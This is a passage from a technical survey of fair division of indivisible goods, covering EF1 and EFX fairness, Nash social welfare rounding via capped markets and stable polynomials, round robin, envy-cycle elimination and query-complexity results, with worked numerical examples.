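Over the six possible orders, agent 1 gets good 1 three times, good 2 once and good 3 twice, for an average value of 55/6. Agent 2 gets good 2 five times and good 3 once, and agent 1 values these at 56/6 on average. Agent 1 competes with agent 3 for her favourite good, while no one competes with agent 2 for hers.

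Freeman and colleagues solved the problem with a procedure based on the probabilistic serial rule of Anna Bogomolnaia and Hervé Moulin. Under this rule, each agent always eats its favourite of the goods left, at a speed of one good per unit of time, so nobody prefers what another agent has eaten. The procedure pauses after each unit of time, draws lots to turn the shares eaten so far into whole goods, and continues with the goods that remain.

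Aziz (2020), in *Simultaneously Achieving Ex-ante and Ex-post Fairness*, gives a simpler method that keeps the probabilities of the original rule. After the eating finishes, the method treats each agent's consumption in each unit of time as belonging to a separate representative, who must receive exactly one good. Birkhoff showed how to write the resulting table of shares as a weighted average of one-to-one assignments. The method takes on the order of (m + n)⁴ time.

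Every outcome is EF1 because an agent values the good she gets in each round at least as much as any good that another agent gets in a later round. Her first good is worth at least as much to her as the other agent's second, her second at least as much as the other's third, and so on, so removing the other agent's first good eliminates any envy.

In the running example, suppose agents stop eating when only worthless goods remain. All four eat good 1 until it runs out after a quarter of a unit of time. Agents 2 and 4 then share good 2, while agent 3 starts on the small goods and agent 4 later joins her. The resulting lottery has four equally likely outcomes, apart from which small goods agents 3 and 4 get:

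| Who gets good 1 | Agent 1's bundle | Agent 2's bundle | Agent 3's bundle | Agent 4's bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | good 1 | nothing | two small goods | good 2, one small good |
| Agent 2 | nothing | good 1 | two small goods | good 2, one small good |
| Agent 3 | nothing | good 2 | good 1, one small good | two small goods |
| Agent 4 | nothing | good 2 | two small goods | good 1, one small good |
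| Expected value | 0.25 | 4.75 | 5.5 | 3 |

All four outcomes are EF1, and the lottery is envy-free ex ante, but it is less efficient than the market lottery, in which the expected values are 0.33, 5, 5 and 5. Agent 4 gets good 1 with probability 1/4, although she values it much less, relative to the other goods, than agents 2 and 3 do. The outcome in which she gets it is the allocation used earlier to show that PO doesn't imply fPO. In every outcome someone gets nothing, so the Nash welfare is zero.

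The eating procedure uses only each agent's ranking of the goods, so the lottery is envy-free for any additive values that fit those rankings. This stronger property is called stochastic-dominance (SD) envy-freeness.

### Combinations that no lottery achieves

Freeman and colleagues prove that no method can always combine the advantages of both lotteries. Suppose agent 1 values two goods at 1 and 2, and agent 2 values them at 1 and 3. An EF1 allocation must give each agent one good. If agent 1 gets good 2, the allocation is not fPO, since she would be just as happy with good 1 and half of good 2, and agent 2 would prefer the other half of good 2 to good 1. The only allocation that is both EF1 and fPO therefore gives good 1 to agent 1, whose value of 1 is below her proportional share of 1.5. So a lottery over allocations that are both EF1 and fPO cannot always be even proportional ex ante.

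The market lottery for these agents is proportional but not EF1. In equilibrium, agent 1 buys all of good 1 and a quarter of good 2, so the lottery gives her both goods with probability 1/4. Agent 2 then gets nothing and envies agent 1 even if we remove good 2 from her bundle.

For the same two agents, SD-envy-freeness conflicts with ex ante fPO. Both prefer good 2, so SD-envy-freeness requires giving each of them half of each good, which gives them values of 1.5 and 2. The market gives agent 1 the same 1.5 and agent 2 a value of 2.25.

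Aziz proves another impossibility that needs only plain PO. Suppose two people divide a painting and three identical prints. The first values the painting at 5, the second values it at 1.5, and both value each print at 1. SD-envy-freeness requires each to have an even chance of getting the painting. When the second person gets it, EF1 requires the first to have at least two prints. Both would gain by trading the painting for two prints, so the outcome is not PO.

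The table summarises Freeman and colleagues' results. Each row is a guarantee before the draw, each column is a guarantee for every outcome of the draw, and "open" marks the cases they could not settle.

| | PROP1 and EF¹₁ | EF1 | EF1 and PO | EF1 and fPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | possible | possible | open | impossible |
| Envy-free | possible | possible | open | impossible |
| Group fair | possible | impossible | impossible | impossible |

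The open cases are difficult because little is known about the structure of allocations that are EF1 and PO but not fPO. Randomising over MNW allocations, or over those found by Barman and colleagues, cannot settle them, since both methods always choose the same allocation for the two agents above. Aziz also proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether a given table of probabilities comes from some lottery over EF1 and PO allocations. All these conflicts disappear if agents value every good at 0 or 1, because there is then a lottery that is envy-free and fPO before the draw and EF1 and fPO after it, and under which no group of agents can gain by misreporting their values.

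### Whether fairness before the draw matters

Caragiannis and colleagues consider lotteries hardly appropriate for Spliddit, because its users divide their goods only once. Having had a fair chance is no comfort to an heir who loses the draw. Freeman and colleagues reply that people may refuse to take part in a procedure they know will favour someone else.

The case for lotteries is stronger when the same people divide similar goods repeatedly. If the agents with values (1, 2) and (1, 3) use MNW every week, agent 2 always gets good 2, because 1 × 3 is greater than 2 × 1. Agent 1 also prefers good 2 but never gets it, only because her preference is weaker.

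A lottery that is envy-free ex ante and EF1 ex post may still leave an agent with little value. Babaioff and Frosh consider n agents who share n − 1 diamonds worth n each and n rocks worth 1 each. One lottery gives every agent a rock and gives a diamond to all but one agent, chosen at random. It has both properties, but the unlucky agent gets a value of 1. If she got all the rocks and the others got one diamond each, everyone would have a value of n.

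For two agents, Babaioff and Frosh give an algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the input size and 1/ε. Its lottery is envy-free ex ante, and every outcome is EFX and gives each agent at least 1 − ε of her maximin share. For three agents, they prove that a proportional lottery over at most six allocations always exists in which everyone gets at least nine tenths of her maximin share. In each of these allocations, any agent could also keep her bundle while the other goods are redistributed to make the allocation EFX. Finding this lottery exactly requires computing maximin shares, which is NP-hard. A faster version weakens the maximin guarantee by a fraction ε and either weakens proportionality by a fraction ε or drops the EFX-based condition.

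## Rounding after a cap on spending per good

When several agents spend all their money on the same good, the Eisenberg-Gale solution does not show how to divide the other goods among them. Cole and Gkatzelis solve this by capping total spending on each good at $1, which is one agent's budget. Only one agent can receive the good, so any money beyond the first dollar comes from agents who will have to get other goods instead. The cap makes them spend that money on other goods, and the rounding can use this spending to allocate them.

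This method gave the first polynomial-time algorithm with a constant approximation ratio. The best earlier ratio was m − n + 1, which grows with the number of goods.

### The capped market

A spending-restricted equilibrium consists of prices and a fractional allocation that meet two conditions:

- Every agent spends her whole budget of $1 on MBB goods.
- The total spending on each good j is min(1, pⱼ).

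A good that costs $1 or less sells out. A good with a price pⱼ above $1 brings in exactly $1, so the agents buy only a fraction 1/pⱼ of it. Cole and colleagues compare the sellers of these goods to dentists and doctors who stop working once they have earned enough. An equilibrium exists whenever there are at least as many goods as agents, because the agents can then spend all their money without exceeding the caps.

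In the running example, the equilibrium prices and spending are:

| | Good 1 | Good 2 | Good 3 | Good 4 | Good 5 | Value per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $10 | $4/3 | $2/3 | $2/3 | $2/3 | |
| Agent 1 | $1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Agent 2 | 0 | $1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Agent 3 | 0 | 0 | $2/3 | $1/3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Agent 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $1/3 | $2/3 | 1.5 |

Agent 1 wants only good 1, and her dollar fills the cap on it, so the price of good 1 has to rise until agents 2 and 3 are willing to buy something else. This happens at $10, when good 1 gives them a value of 15/10 = 1.5 per dollar, the same as the cheaper goods. Nine tenths of good 1 and a quarter of good 2 go unsold. Agents 2 and 3 had identical shares in the uncapped market, but now agent 2 spends her money on good 2 and agent 3 spends hers on small goods.

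Good 1 could also cost more than $10, because agent 1 would still spend her dollar on it. So equilibrium prices are not unique, unlike in the ordinary Fisher market. Cole and colleagues prove that the total spending on each good is still unique.

We can't add the cap to the Eisenberg-Gale programme as a constraint, because the spending on good j, pⱼ Σᵢ xᵢⱼ, multiplies the programme's variables, the shares xᵢⱼ, by a price that is a variable of the dual. Cole and Gkatzelis therefore adapted Orlin's price-raising algorithm, which still runs in strongly polynomial time with the cap.

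### A bound close to the optimum

The capped prices also give a much tighter upper bound on the best integral Nash welfare. We first rescale each agent's values so that she gets a value of 1 per dollar from her MBB goods. Each MBB good is then worth exactly its price to her, and no good is worth more than its price. Cole and Gkatzelis prove that, with these values, the Nash welfare of any integral allocation is at most

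(the product of all prices above 1)^(1/n).

They prove it by moving goods between agents, but there is a shorter argument. Let qⱼ = min(1, pⱼ) be the spending on good j. These amounts add up to n, because the agents spend all their money. For any integral allocation, let Pᵢ be the product of the prices above 1 in agent i's bundle, or 1 if there are none, and let Qᵢ be the sum of the qⱼ in her bundle.

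1. Agent i values good j at no more than its price, which is qⱼ × max(1, pⱼ). If the good is in her bundle, this is at most qⱼPᵢ.
2. Adding these up over the bundle, she values it at no more than PᵢQᵢ.
3. The product of all the agents' values is therefore at most the product of the prices above 1, multiplied by Q₁ × … × Qₙ.
4. The Qᵢ add up to n, so their average is 1 and their product is at most 1.

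In the running example, the product of the prices above 1 is 10 × 4/3 = 13.33. The rescaling multiplied agent 1's values by 10 and the other agents' by 2/3, so it multiplied the product of the four values by 10 × (2/3)³ = 2.963. In the original units the bound is therefore (13.33/2.963)^(1/4) = 4.5^(1/4), or about 1.457. The true optimum is 1.414, and the Eisenberg-Gale bound was 2.54.

The improvement is larger in the earlier instance with two identical agents, ten goods worth 1 each and one worth 2,048. Under the cap, the small goods cost $0.10 each and the large one $204.80, so the bound is 10 × √204.8, or about 143. This exactly equals the best integral Nash welfare, whereas the Eisenberg-Gale bound was 1,029.

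### The rounding

The rounding starts by removing cycles from the spending graph, as Barman and Krishnamurthy also do, so that it becomes a forest. Cole and Gkatzelis choose one agent in each tree as its root. Each good then has a parent, which is the agent next to it on the side of the root. Any other agents who buy the good are its children. The algorithm then takes these steps:

1. Give every good without children to its parent, who is its only buyer.
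2. Give every good that costs $0.50 or less to its parent.
3. For each remaining good, keep the links to its parent and to the child who spends the most on it, and cut the links to any other children.
4. Give the remaining goods to agents still linked to them, at most one per agent, in the way that maximises Nash welfare.

In step 4, each agent can receive at most one more good, so the logarithm of her final value depends only on which good she gets. Finding the best assignment is therefore a standard matching problem, which is easy to solve.

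In the running example, we choose agent 3 as the root of the tree she shares with agent 4. Step 1 gives good 1 to agent 1, good 2 to agent 2, good 3 to agent 3 and good 5 to agent 4. Good 4 costs $0.67, so it stays unassigned until step 4, when either agent 3 or agent 4 can get it. Either choice gives a product of 4, which is the optimum.

### Why the loss is limited

When step 4 begins, each remaining good has links to exactly two agents. A tree with k agents therefore has k − 1 goods left, so one agent must go without. The algorithm could leave out any of the k agents by making that agent the root and giving each good to whichever of its two agents is farther from the root. Every good left costs more than $0.50, so the agent who gets it receives a rescaled value of more than 1/2.

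The agent who misses out needs to have received enough in the earlier steps. Cole and Gkatzelis show that at least one agent in each tree has:

- The k agents spent k dollars in the equilibrium.
- Only the root of the tree can have lost a good in steps 2 and 3, and she lost at most one. She spent no more than $0.50 on it, because either the good cost no more than that or another child spent at least as much as she did, and the total could not exceed $1.
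- At least k − 1/2 dollars therefore went to goods that the tree's agents already own or will get in step 4.
- The cap limits spending on the k − 1 goods left for step 4 to k − 1 dollars.
- The goods that these agents already own are therefore worth at least 1/2 to them in total, and some agent has at least 1/(2k).

If that agent misses out, the product of the tree's values is at least (1/2)^(k−1) × 1/(2k) = 1/(2ᵏk). Step 4 picks the best matching, so it does at least as well. Goods that cost more than $1 only help, because each goes to a different agent, who gets at least its price instead of 1/2. These prices are the factors in the upper bound, so they cancel when we compare the product with that bound.

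Over all the trees, the Nash welfare is therefore smaller than the upper bound by a factor of at most 2 × (the product of the tree sizes)^(1/n). The tree sizes add up to n, so this factor is largest when every tree has the size k that maximises k^(1/k). The maximum is e^(1/e), about 1.445, at k = e, so the approximation ratio is at most 2e^(1/e), about 2.889.

This analysis assumes a case that cannot occur, in which one agent has only 1/(2k) and all the others have only 1/2. Suppose a tree has three agents and the one who misses out has 1/6. She had at least as much as the others before step 4, so each of them ends up with at most 1/6 plus the value of one good. The three agents' goods received at least $2.50 of spending in total, so the other two each have at least 7/6. The product is then at least 1/6 × (7/6)² = 0.227, compared with the 1/24 = 0.042 that the first analysis allowed.

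Cole and colleagues used this observation to show that the product is at least 1/2ᵏ times the prices above 1 in the tree, which lowers the approximation ratio to 2.

The algorithm's approximation factor is no better than 2 in the worst case. Suppose there are z + 1 agents and 2z goods. Each of the first z agents wants two goods of her own, one that she values at 1/2 and another that she values at 1/2 + 1/z. The last agent wants only the z goods that the others value at 1/2, and she values each of them at 1. Each good's price equals its value to the agent among the first z who wants it, and the last agent spends 1/z on each of the goods she wants. If she is the root, step 2 gives her all z of them because each costs only $0.50, and everyone else is left with a value of just over 1/2. Giving her only one of these goods and leaving the rest with the other agents who want them would, with z =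 100, achieve about 1.87 times the algorithm's Nash welfare, and the ratio approaches 2 as z grows.

### The cap as part of a convex programme

Cole and colleagues found that Shmyrev's convex programme for the Fisher market, published in 2009, can include the cap. Its variables are the amounts of money bᵢⱼ that agent i spends on good j, and qⱼ is the total spent on good j. With budgets of $1, the programme is:

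- maximise Σᵢⱼ bᵢⱼ log vᵢⱼ − Σⱼ qⱼ log qⱼ
- subject to Σᵢ bᵢⱼ = qⱼ for every good j,
- Σⱼ bᵢⱼ = 1 for every agent i,
- bᵢⱼ ≥ 0 for every agent i and good j.

Without a cap, qⱼ is the price of good j. The derivative of the objective with respect to bᵢⱼ is log(vᵢⱼ/qⱼ) − 1, so the objective rises when an agent moves money to a good that gives her more value per dollar. At the optimum, each agent therefore spends only on MBB goods.

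Shmyrev's programme for the Fisher market and Eisenberg and Gale's have the same dual, up to a change of variables. Taking logarithms of the constraints in Eisenberg and Gale's dual, and writing rⱼ = log pⱼ and γᵢ = −log βᵢ, turns that dual into minimising Σⱼ e^(rⱼ) + Σᵢ γᵢ subject to γᵢ + rⱼ ≥ log vᵢⱼ. These constraints are linear in the new variables, and the dual of the resulting programme is Shmyrev's.

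In Shmyrev's programme the cap is qⱼ ≤ 1, a linear constraint on the programme's variables. If μⱼ ≥ 0 is its multiplier, the KKT conditions are those of the capped market with prices pⱼ = qⱼe^(μⱼ). When spending on a good is below $1, μⱼ = 0 and the price equals the spending, but when spending reaches $1, the price can exceed it. Cole and colleagues also show that the capped market has rational equilibrium prices when the inputs are rational, so a general solver can find the equilibrium in polynomial time.

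The optimal value of the programme gives the same upper bound as before, without rescaling the agents' values. In the running example, agent 2's dollar on good 2 adds log 2 to the objective, and the other agents' spending adds nothing, because they value each good they buy at 1. The three small goods each have q = 2/3, so the second sum adds −3 × (2/3) log(2/3) = log 2.25. The total is log 4.5, so the bound is the fourth root of 4.5, about 1.457.

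We can also see from this programme why the cap is harmless for whole goods. Suppose all the money spent on a good must come from one agent. For a fixed allocation, the objective is largest when every agent divides her dollar among her goods in proportion to their value to her, and it then equals the logarithm of the product of the agents' values. The programme therefore finds the integral allocation with the largest product. Since no agent has more than $1 to spend, the cap excludes only fractional solutions in which several agents together spend more than $1 on the same good.

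Since the rounded allocation is within a factor of 2 of this bound, the integrality gap of the capped programme is at most 2. Cole and colleagues show that it is at least e^(1/e), about 1.445, using instances like this one. Three agents each have a private good worth 1/3 to them and nothing to the others, and all three value two further goods at a very large V. In equilibrium, each agent spends 1/3 on her private good and 2/3 on the valuable ones, and the bound is V^(2/3). In an optimal integral allocation, one agent gets only her private good, so the geometric mean of the agents' values is about (V²/3)^(1/3), and the bound is too high by a factor of about 3^(1/3), or 1.442. With more agents, private goods worth 1/e, and a fraction close to 1/e of the agents getting no valuable good, the factor approaches e^(1/e).

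Comparing an algorithm with this bound therefore cannot prove a ratio below e^(1/e). Viswanathan obtains a slightly lower ratio by using a different relaxation, the configuration linear programme.

### Rounding with polynomials instead of prices

Anari, Oveis Gharan and colleagues (2016), in *Nash Social Welfare, Matrix Permanent, and Stable Polynomials*, avoid the gap in another way, without a market. They give each good a positive weight yⱼ, such that the weights of any n goods multiply to at least 1. For each fractional allocation, they consider the smallest value of the product of the agents' weighted values, Πᵢ Σⱼ xᵢⱼvᵢⱼyⱼ, over all such weights. Their relaxation maximises this smallest value. If several agents depend on the same good, a low weight on it makes the product very small. In the running example, suppose good 1 has weight 1/1,000 and the others have weight 10, which is allowed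 because 10 × 10 × 10/1,000 = 1. The product for the Eisenberg-Gale solution then falls from 41.7 to less than a millionth, because agents 1, 2 and 3 have only shares of good 1.

Anari and colleagues round the best fractional allocation by giving each good j to agent i with probability xᵢⱼ, independently of the other goods. The expected product of the agents' values is a sum of certain coefficients of the polynomial in the yⱼ. This polynomial is real stable, meaning that it has real coefficients and is never zero when all its variables have positive imaginary parts. They use this property to prove that the expected product is at least e^(−n) times the optimum, which corresponds to a ratio of e, about 2.718, for Nash welfare.

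The expected product may come mostly from rare outcomes, so repeating the draw a few times does not reliably give a good allocation. The algorithm therefore assigns the goods one at a time, choosing each recipient so that the expected product hardly falls. It estimates these expectations with a randomised method for computing permanents and reaches the ratio with high probability.

The polynomial method's ratio is worse than the capped market's 2, but the method relies less on the structure of the problem. Anari, Mai and colleagues (2016), in *Nash Social Welfare for Indivisible Items under Separable, Piecewise-Linear Concave Utilities*, extended both methods to goods that come in several copies, where each further copy may be worth less to an agent. They had expected this problem to have no constant-factor algorithm, since finding equilibria for such values is PPAD-hard when goods are divisible.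 For the market method, they changed the market so that an agent pays for each copy in proportion to the value she gets from it, even if she then pays different prices for identical copies. An equilibrium of this market can be computed in polynomial time, and rounding it also gives a ratio of 2. The polynomial method gives e², about 7.4.

### Fairness after rounding

The capped rounding gives each agent only MBB goods, so its allocation is fPO. It need not be EF1, however. Barman and colleagues give an instance with five agents and seven goods in which every rounding of the capped equilibrium fails:

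| | Price | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 | Agent 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good 1 | $3/4 | 3/4 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Good 2 | $3/4 | 0 | 3/4 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Good 3 | $3/4 | 0 | 0 | 3/4 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Good 4 | $3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Good 5 | $2/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Good 6 | $2/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Good 7 | $2/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

No good costs more than $1, so the cap has no effect. Agents 1, 2 and 3 each buy their own good and a third of good 4, while agents 4 and 5 each buy their own good and half of good 7. After rounding, one of the first three agents has two goods, and either agent 4 or agent 5 has a single good worth 2/3 to her. She values each of the two goods held by that agent from the first three at 0.7, so she still envies that agent when either good is removed.

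There is an envy-free allocation that gives agent 4 goods 5 and 7, agent 5 goods 4 and 6, and the first three agents their own goods. The product of the values is 0.769, slightly higher than the 0.75 of every rounding. No rounding can produce this allocation because agent 5 had no share of good 4 before rounding.

The algorithm's allocation can even violate PROP1, which Barman and Krishnamurthy's rounding of the uncapped market always satisfies. Garg and McGlaughlin (2020), in *Improving Nash Social Welfare Approximations of Indivisible Goods*, give an instance in which an agent whose proportional share is 11/12 ends up with a value of 0.4, and no single extra good would bring her up to that share. This happens because step 4 determines who misses out using only Nash welfare.

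Garg and McGlaughlin therefore choose that agent differently. Within each tree, they go through the agents in decreasing order of the value they already have, and leave out the first one who would have a value of at least 1 if she got one of the unassigned goods linked to her. Such an agent always exists, because an agent at the far end of the tree has lost no goods, so adding the one unassigned good next to her would give her at least her equilibrium value of 1. The agent they choose also has a value of at least 1/(2k), so the ratio of 2 still holds.

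Garg and McGlaughlin prove that the result is PROP1 by using the prices to bound each agent's proportional share. Suppose h goods cost more than $1. The other goods cost n − h dollars in total, so their total rescaled value to any agent is at most n − h. If her favourite good is worth v to her, her proportional share is at most (n − h + hv)/n, which is no more than the larger of 1 and v. If v is above 1, she either has her favourite good already or would reach her share by adding it. Otherwise her share is at most 1, and they show that adding one more good always brings her to that level.

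A similar argument shows that each agent's maximin share is at most 1. If she divides the goods into n bundles, at least n − h of them contain no good that costs more than $1. Those bundles are together worth at most n − h to her, so at least one is worth at most 1. Every agent gets at least 1/(2n), and therefore at least 1/(2n) of her maximin share. Barman and colleagues show that no method that always produces fPO allocations can guarantee more than 1/n of the maximin share, so this guarantee is within a factor of 2 of the best possible.

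The algorithm thus finds, in strongly polynomial time, an allocation that is PO and PROP1, has at least half the optimal Nash welfare and satisfies this maximin-share bound. The allocation can still violate EF1. Suppose three agents have the same values for three large goods worth 2/3 each and 100 small goods worth 0.01 each. In one equilibrium, agents 1 and 2 each buy one large good and half of the third, and agent 3 buys all the small ones. Rounding gives the third large good to agent 1 or agent 2 and leaves the other with a value of only 2/3. She values agent 3's bundle at 0.99 even after one small good is removed, which violates EF1. The allocation is still PROP1 because one more large good would bring her above her share of 1.

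## Round robin and envy-cycle elimination

Rounding a market outcome can break EF1, but round robin and envy-cycle elimination give out whole goods one at a time and keep the allocation EF1 after every step. They need no prices, fractional allocation or solver.

### Round robin

The agents take turns in a fixed order, each picking her favourite remaining good, until no goods are left. With additive values, the allocation is always EF1. To see why, compare any two agents i and k, and call one pass through the order a round.

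- If i picks before k, then k's good was still there when i picked hers, in every round. Agent i therefore values each of her picks at least as much as k's pick from the same round, and she doesn't envy k.
- If i picks after k, each of her picks came before k's pick in the next round, so removing k's first pick ends any envy, as in the eating procedure.

In the running example, suppose that agents who want none of the remaining goods still have to take one. Two of the possible orders give these results, with each agent's value in brackets:

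| Order | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 | Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | goods 1 and 5 (1) | good 2 (2) | good 3 (1) | good 4 (1) | 1.19 |
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | good 4 (0) | good 2 (2) | good 3 (1) | goods 1 and 5 (4) | 0 |

Both allocations are EF1 and neither is PO. The first is the wasteful allocation discussed earlier, and in the second agent 1 again holds a small good that she doesn't want. Good 1 is everyone's favourite, so agent 1 gets it only if she picks first. Agent 2 must also pick before agent 4, who would otherwise take good 2. Only three of the 24 picking orders meet both conditions, and the other 21 give a Nash welfare of zero. EF1 alone therefore doesn't guarantee positive Nash welfare.

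Letting agents pass would remove some of the waste. With the order 1, 2, 3, 4 it would produce the MNW allocation, because good 5 would go to agent 3. But round robin can be inefficient even when everybody values everything. In the earlier example with a painting and three prints, if the person who values the painting at 1.5 picks first, she gets the painting and one print, and both people would again gain by trading the painting for the other two prints.

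### Envy-cycle elimination

The proof for round robin adds up comparisons between single goods, so it needs additive values. Suppose two agents divide three matching chairs and three lamps. Agent 1 wants only the chairs. Agent 2 values each lamp at 2 and a single chair at 1, but two or more chairs at 10. If agent 1 goes first, agent 2 prefers a lamp at each of her turns and finishes with three lamps, worth 6 to her. She values agent 1's chairs at 10 even after one is removed, so the allocation is not EF1.

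In 2004 Richard Lipton and co-authors published a method that works for all monotone values, meaning that extra goods never make a bundle worse. Its central object is the envy graph, which has an arrow from each agent to everyone she envies. Starting with empty bundles, the method repeats two steps:

1. If the arrows form a cycle, every agent in the cycle takes the bundle of the agent she envies. Repeat until there are no cycles.
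2. Give any remaining good to an agent whom nobody envies.

Step 2 is always possible. If every agent were envied by someone, we could follow the arrows backwards forever. Since there are finitely many agents, we would eventually revisit one, which would give a cycle.

To prove EF1, take any final bundle and let g be the last good added to it. Just before g was added, nobody envied the bundle's owner, so every agent valued her own bundle at least as much as this one without g. Bundles may have changed hands since, but an agent only swaps for a bundle she prefers, and gaining a good never lowers her value, so every agent still values her own bundle at least as much as that one without g.

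With the chairs and lamps, the method might give the first chair to agent 1, the second to agent 2 and the third to agent 1. Agent 2 then envies agent 1, so all the lamps go to agent 2. She values her final bundle at 7 and agent 1's two chairs at 10, but removing one of those chairs leaves a value of only 1.

In the running example, the result depends heavily on choices that the method leaves open. Giving each good in turn to the lowest-numbered agent whom nobody envies produces the MNW allocation. But the rules also allow good 1 to go to agent 4, good 2 to agent 3 and good 3 to agent 2. Agents 2 and 3 then envy each other and swap goods. Agent 1 envies agent 4, but nobody who could trade good 1 wants anything from agent 1, and she ends up with a value of zero wherever goods 4 and 5 go.

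Dupré la Tour and Igarashi (2026), in *Computing EF1 Allocations with Few Value Queries*, show that at most n(n − 1)/2 trades happen between the allocation of one good and the next. They rank each agent's bundle by how many of the other bundles she values strictly less. The n agents' ranks add up to at most n(n − 1), and every trade along a cycle raises the rank of at least two agents. Hoefer and Varricchio, in their lecture notes *Fair Division of Indivisible Goods*, give a total running time on the order of n³m steps, plus mn evaluations of bundles.

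### How little the agents must reveal

In round robin, agents only name their favourite remaining good, so they never have to assign numerical values. Envy-cycle elimination requires them to compare whole bundles. In both, the number of questions agents must answer grows at least in proportion to the number of goods, which is a burden for groups such as the ten siblings on Spliddit with 1,400 inherited goods.

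Researchers count the questions in two ways. A value query asks an agent for her exact value for a bundle, and a comparison query asks which of two bundles she prefers. Two value queries can replace one comparison. For two or three agents with additive values, earlier work found EF1 allocations with on the order of log m queries of either kind, and no deterministic method can do better. Two papers from November 2026 extended this to any number of agents.

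Lin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Logarithmic Comparison-Query Complexity for EF1 Allocations*, find an EF1 allocation with on the order of n⁸ log m comparisons. They set aside the few goods that matter most to some agent, arrange the others in bundles that everyone considers balanced, and then move goods gradually between bundles. A topological theorem guarantees that at some point in this process every agent can have an acceptable bundle, and a form of binary search finds that point. Checking whether a given allocation is EF1 can take many more comparisons than finding an EF1 allocation. The number can be proportional to m even for two agents with identical additive values.

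Dupré la Tour and Igarashi use on the order of n⁵ log² m value queries. Their method keeps a small "core" of goods whose individual values it knows, and works in rounds:

1. Divide all the goods outside the core into n bundles that every agent values equally, splitting goods where necessary. At most n(n − 1) goods need splitting.
2. Take out the split goods. Every agent now values each bundle at no more than 1/n of what was divided.
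3. Add the split goods and the core to these bundles by envy-cycle elimination.
4. Stop if nobody envies a bundle that received nothing in step 3. Otherwise, one of the split goods must be worth a lot to the envious agent, so move it to the core and start again.

The bundles that received something in step 3 need no check, because the argument about the last good applies to them. Step 1 needs few value queries because the method treats large blocks of goods as single goods. It begins with one block, cuts blocks in half, queries only the values of the halves, and uses linear algebra to adjust the shares until few blocks remain split. For 1,400 goods, 11 rounds of halving are enough. The method rounds a fractional division, as the market methods do, but without prices.

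For the ten siblings, ignoring constant factors, n⁵ log² m is about 11 million and n⁸ log m is about a billion, while reporting every value takes 14,000 answers. The new bounds help when there are few agents and very many goods, for example when a method approximates a cake by thousands of thin slices. Dupré la Tour and Igarashi's method also runs in polynomial time, while a straightforward implementation of Lin and colleagues' method takes time m^(O(n)).

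### From EF1 to EFX

Envy-cycle elimination ensures that removing the last good added to a bundle ends all envy of it. EFX requires this for every good in the bundle. If values are additive and all agents rank the goods in the same order, the algorithm achieves EFX by adding the most valuable goods first, because the last good in each bundle is then the one that everybody values least. This argument fails when agents disagree about which goods are least valuable. Hoefer and Varricchio report that, with identical additive values, giving each good in this order to the agent whose bundle is worth least so far also comes within a factor of 1.061 of the best Nash welfare.

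Round robin falls further short of EFX the longer it goes on. Anholcer, Bartkowiak and colleagues (2026), in *First In, Last Out*, study agents who value their m goods at m, m − 1 and so on down to 1. With n agents and T rounds, ending the envy can require removing about √(2(n − 1)T/n) of the least valued goods from a bundle. With ten agents and 50 rounds, that is about 9.5 goods. A "snake" draft, which reverses the order every other round, lowers the figure to about 8.9, and no ordering of the rounds gets much below 8.6.

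For two agents, cut-and-choose gives EFX. One agent divides the goods into two parts so that either would be EFX for her, and the other chooses. To find such a division, she can start from any split. As long as the better part contains a good it could lose and still be better, she moves that good to the other part.

The case of three agents needs a longer argument, and the first proof for additive values was intricate. In November 2026, Alkassar and colleagues gave a short proof of a more general case, with help from an AI system. They call a bundle feasible for agent 0 if the other goods can be divided between agents 1 and 2 so that the EFX condition holds for both of them. Agent 0 receives her favourite feasible bundle. The main lemma is that agents 1 and 2 can then divide the rest so that EFX still holds for both of them and removing any one good from either of their bundles leaves a bundle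 that is feasible for agent 0. She values her own bundle at least as much as any other feasible one, so the allocation is EFX for her as well.

The lemma relies on cut-and-choose between agents 1 and 2, where each must also keep a certain minimum value. If neither can cut, the same goods can be split in two ways such that agent 1 prefers both parts of the first split to both parts of the second, and agent 2 prefers the reverse. This can't happen if both agents have additive values, since each agent's values for the two parts of any split add up to the same total. The third agent's values can be any monotone function.

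### Where EFX fails

The first instance without an EFX allocation came from a computer search in April 2026. *EFX Need Not Exist* uses a logical formula that has a solution exactly when some instance of a given size has no EFX allocation. A solver proved that an EFX allocation always exists for three agents and seven goods, and an analysis of that proof led to a counterexample with eight goods. The counterexample consisted of three rankings of all 256 bundles, which are hard to check by hand. Mackenzie and Suzuki (2026), in *Counterexamples to EFX for Submodular and Subadditive Valuations*, then found instances that people can check by hand.

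In the version that *EFX Need Not Exist* now presents, there are two goods of each of the types A, B and C, and two further goods, x and y. Each of the agents a, b and c has her own type, and their preferences are the same apart from this relabelling. The construction has two stages:

1. Each agent values a bundle by the best pair in it. Agent a likes an A with y best, then a B with a C, then an A with x. Apart from relabelling, only one allocation is EFX: agent a gets A and y, agent b gets B, C, C and x, and agent c gets A and B.
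2. Now make the triple B, C, x worth more to agent a than any pair, and change the others' values in the same way. Agent a then envies agent b even after one C is gone, so the allocation is no longer EFX.

The second stage yields no new EFX allocation. Every such triple contains x, so at most one agent can hold such a triple, and the preferences of the other two agents then rule out every placement of y.

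The values in this example can be submodular, meaning that a good never adds more to a bundle than it adds to a smaller part of that bundle. For instance, each good may cover certain features, with a bundle's value being the total weight of the features it covers. EFX can therefore fail even with diminishing returns. With three agents, however, an EFX allocation always exists if at most one good may be left out. For submodular values, there is always an allocation in which every agent values her own bundle at least half as much as any other bundle with any one good removed. No general guarantee can raise this fraction above about 0.958.

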